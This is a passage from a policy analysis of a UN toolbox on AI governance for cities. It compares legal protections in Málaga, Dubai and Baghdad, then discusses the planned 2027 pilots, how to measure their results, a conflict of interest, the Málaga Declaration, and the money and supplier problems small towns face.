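The United Arab Emirates' 2021 federal data protection law lets people object to some automated decisions, but it excludes government bodies that process personal data. A Dubai resident could use it to object to an online shop's automated refusal, but not to a city department's.

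Dubai also has its own 2015 data law, which covers how public bodies classify, publish and share data. The law could affect what information an AI system receives, but not how carefully an official reviews its output. Dubai's international financial centre has rules on AI that processes personal data, but they apply in the centre, not to city departments.

Dubai published AI ethics guidelines and a self-assessment tool in 2019, both voluntary. The toolbox therefore adds to the voluntary guidance the city already had. Departments may also have internal instructions on AI, which would bind staff but not necessarily give residents a right to complain.

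In Baghdad, the most relevant protections are in Iraq's 2005 constitution. Article 17 protects personal privacy, and Article 100 forbids any law that would make an administrative decision immune from appeal. If the city refuses a resident a permit, the resident should therefore have some way to challenge the refusal, whether or not software was involved. But an appeal comes after the harm, and neither article requires a city to test its software or train the officials who use it. U4SSC did not specify in its announcement which Iraqi rules on data or AI will apply to the pilot.

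| City | Main binding rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Málaga | The AI Act, the GDPR and Spanish administrative law | High-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Dubai | The emirate's data law of 2015 | The federal data protection law excludes government bodies |
| Baghdad | Constitutional rights to privacy and appeal | These rights are general and apply mostly after a decision |

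The toolbox could make the most difference in Dubai and Baghdad, where residents have fewer specific rights to rely on, but those residents would also have the most trouble getting their cities to follow it.

### The pilots as announced

U4SSC has announced only an outline of the 2027 pilots. The pilot cities are to apply the guidance, test its tools, measure the impact and share their experience, which will help shape the next release. ITU and UN-Habitat have invited cities of all sizes to join. A city can express interest or send feedback by email until 31 March 2027, and can first attend the online information session on 17 December 2026.

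The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the results. It does not name the AI systems the three cities will test or an independent evaluator. It also does not define success, mention funding, or give a date for the next release. U4SSC could still settle all of this before testing begins, and the December session would be a good time to ask about it.

The pilots could easily look successful on measures that don't show whether residents benefit. Suppose a city has 40 AI systems, and the number with a named accountable official rises from 10 to 40. The city has better records, but residents may notice no difference. A more useful measure would be the share of people complaining about an AI-assisted decision who reached someone who could change it. If that share rose from 30% to 70%, naming officials would be helping residents.

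Even then, any improvement in Málaga's oversight might come from the AI Act rather than the toolbox, because the city will probably spend part of 2027 preparing for the Act. The evaluators could check this by comparing Málaga with a similar Spanish city that is not a pilot. If both improved equally, the Act or some other national change would be the more likely explanation.

There is also a conflict of interest, because U4SSC's chair, Okan Geray, works for Digital Dubai, and Dubai is one of the first cities to test U4SSC's guidance. Geray also wrote U4SSC's 2025 framework (ITU, 2025). Digital Dubai helped ITU and the UN's computing centre launch a separate initiative on AI and virtual worlds for cities (ITU, 2026).

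None of this shows that anyone will misreport the results. Geray did not lead the work on the toolbox, and a city whose staff know the guidance well may test it more thoroughly. But Digital Dubai has a reason to want the pilot to succeed, and U4SSC has a reason to want a good report from its chair's employer. People with no ties to either should assess Dubai's results. The reports on Bonao and San Pedro de Macorís show that U4SSC already has a process for checking data from cities. The pilot would need a more demanding check, because correctly reported data can still leave out residents whom a system harmed.

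### The Málaga Declaration

Málaga had made promises about AI before the toolbox came out. In September 2026 it hosted the congress of RECI, a Spanish smart-city network of more than 170 cities and provincial councils. The congress ended with the Málaga Declaration on the ethics of AI in cities, which contains 11 commitments.

The organisers had promised the "signing" of a joint commitment by the network's cities (RECI, 2026). Instead, according to Interempresas' *La Declaración de Málaga fija 11 compromisos para usar IA responsable*, Málaga councillor Alicia Izquierdo handed the text to RECI's general coordinator, Javier Peña, and RECI agreed to put it to its assembly for approval. Until the assembly votes, the Declaration is closer to a proposal than to a commitment by 170 local governments.

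The Declaration's commitments include human oversight of AI systems, data protection, cybersecurity, safeguards in technology contracts, staff training, cooperation between cities and environmental sustainability. Most of these overlap with the toolbox, but the Declaration came seven weeks earlier and draws on a practical guide from the Spanish Federation of Municipalities and Provinces (FEMP). datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data site, describes the guide as a reference to help local bodies adopt AI responsibly. The FEMP guide is another example of voluntary guidance gaining influence, though so far it has influenced only the Declaration, which is also voluntary.

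Unlike U4SSC's announcement, the Declaration sets a deadline. Before the next RECI congress, each local body is supposed to produce an accessible inventory of the AI systems it uses and assess its own maturity with FEMP's method. Anyone can see whether a city has published an inventory, but it is harder to check whether the list is complete, as Helsinki's register shows. The maturity assessments are weaker evidence still, because each city will grade itself.

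These documents could still help with the pilot. If many RECI members use the same method in the same year, evaluators will be able to compare Málaga with other Spanish cities.

### Reactions to the toolbox

Most coverage of the launch repeated the UN's text. Gibson's article follows the release almost word for word, and the Spanish news agency Europa Press ran ITU's version in its press release section. The longest article, by MoveTheNeedle.news, adds examples from four cities but quotes no independent critic. A month after the launch, no researcher or city outside the project seems to have published an assessment. That is a short time to read a technical report and try it out, so the lack of assessments is not evidence of approval or indifference.

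Earlier in 2026, the Colombian architect and urban researcher Gynna Millan warned in Global Issues' *Building the smart city* that technology could become "a tool for control". She thought that cities where informal settlements lack basic infrastructure or reliable internet should judge technology by whether it improves daily life. The toolbox's rule of starting from the city's problem fits this view well. But a government that wants to watch its residents can present surveillance as a response to an urban problem, such as crime or illegal building, and voluntary guidance will not stop it.

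At a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July, Berlin's representative, Karen Lassmann, spoke about trust in AI and differences in capacity between cities. Global Cities Hub's *Cities at the Centre of AI Governance at ‘AI for Good’* reports that participants in the session saw international standards as a way to make conditions more equal.

### Enforcement, money and suppliers

The obvious objection to the toolbox is that only careful cities will follow it. New York's technology office rejected all seven recommendations in the Comptroller's audit of MyCity, and it could easily ignore a UN report too, since U4SSC has far less standing in New York than the Comptroller had.

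The arguments for voluntary guidance are mostly practical. The UN cannot pass a law for cities, and its member states would probably take years to agree on a treaty, if they agreed at all. Even UN-Habitat's *International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities* (2025), which are also voluntary, took about two years to draft. Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct if the pilots reveal a mistake. And binding rules can be delayed, as the EU's were by 16 months for the uses that matter most to benefits offices. A city that adopts the toolbox's safeguards in early 2027 could protect people almost a year before the law requires it to.

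This defence is persuasive for cities that want to act well but do not know how. The toolbox can help other cities only indirectly, by giving councillors, journalists and residents a standard to quote. For example, a councillor who asks who can switch off an AI system may be more likely to get an answer if the UN has told cities to have one.

Money is a harder problem because it also affects cities with good intentions. UN-Habitat (2025) told its member states that local governments lacked adequate laws, digital infrastructure, skills and funding. It also reported that 51% of public authorities had difficulty involving local communities, and that only 20% of residents actively took part in smart city projects. The toolbox asks cities to consult affected groups about their riskiest systems, and many cities already find this kind of consultation hard.

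The first pilots may reveal little about how small towns would cope, because even Málaga, the smallest of the three cities, has nearly 600,000 inhabitants. Suppose a town of 20,000 has one computer specialist, who works 220 days a year, and a proper impact assessment takes her 15 days. Three assessments would take 45 days, about a fifth of her working year, and she would still have to look after the town's computers.

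Sharing the work would save time. If ten such towns bought the same software and each assessed it alone, the work would take a total of 150 days. If one town did the full assessment and the other nine spent three days each adapting it to their own residents and staff, the total would fall to 42 days. A network like RECI could organise this, and U4SSC could make it easier by publishing the pilots' completed assessments along with its blank templates. Each town would still have to make its own changes, because an assessment from a town with four benefits officers will not fit a town with only one.

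Small towns also have little bargaining power with suppliers. A company that sells the same product to hundreds of customers has little reason to open its records when one town asks, whatever the toolbox recommends. Towns that buy together could insist on better terms, and a national law could make those terms compulsory for everyone.

Cities could also reduce this dependence by using AI models that they can inspect and run themselves. Global Cities Hub is discussing open-source models such as Apertus with its members, and hopes these models will give cities more control and better protect residents' data. It plans to present its first findings at an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, while the pilots are under way. An open model would let a city keep its own records and decide when to change versions. But a town with one computer specialist would probably have to pay another company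 to run and maintain the model.
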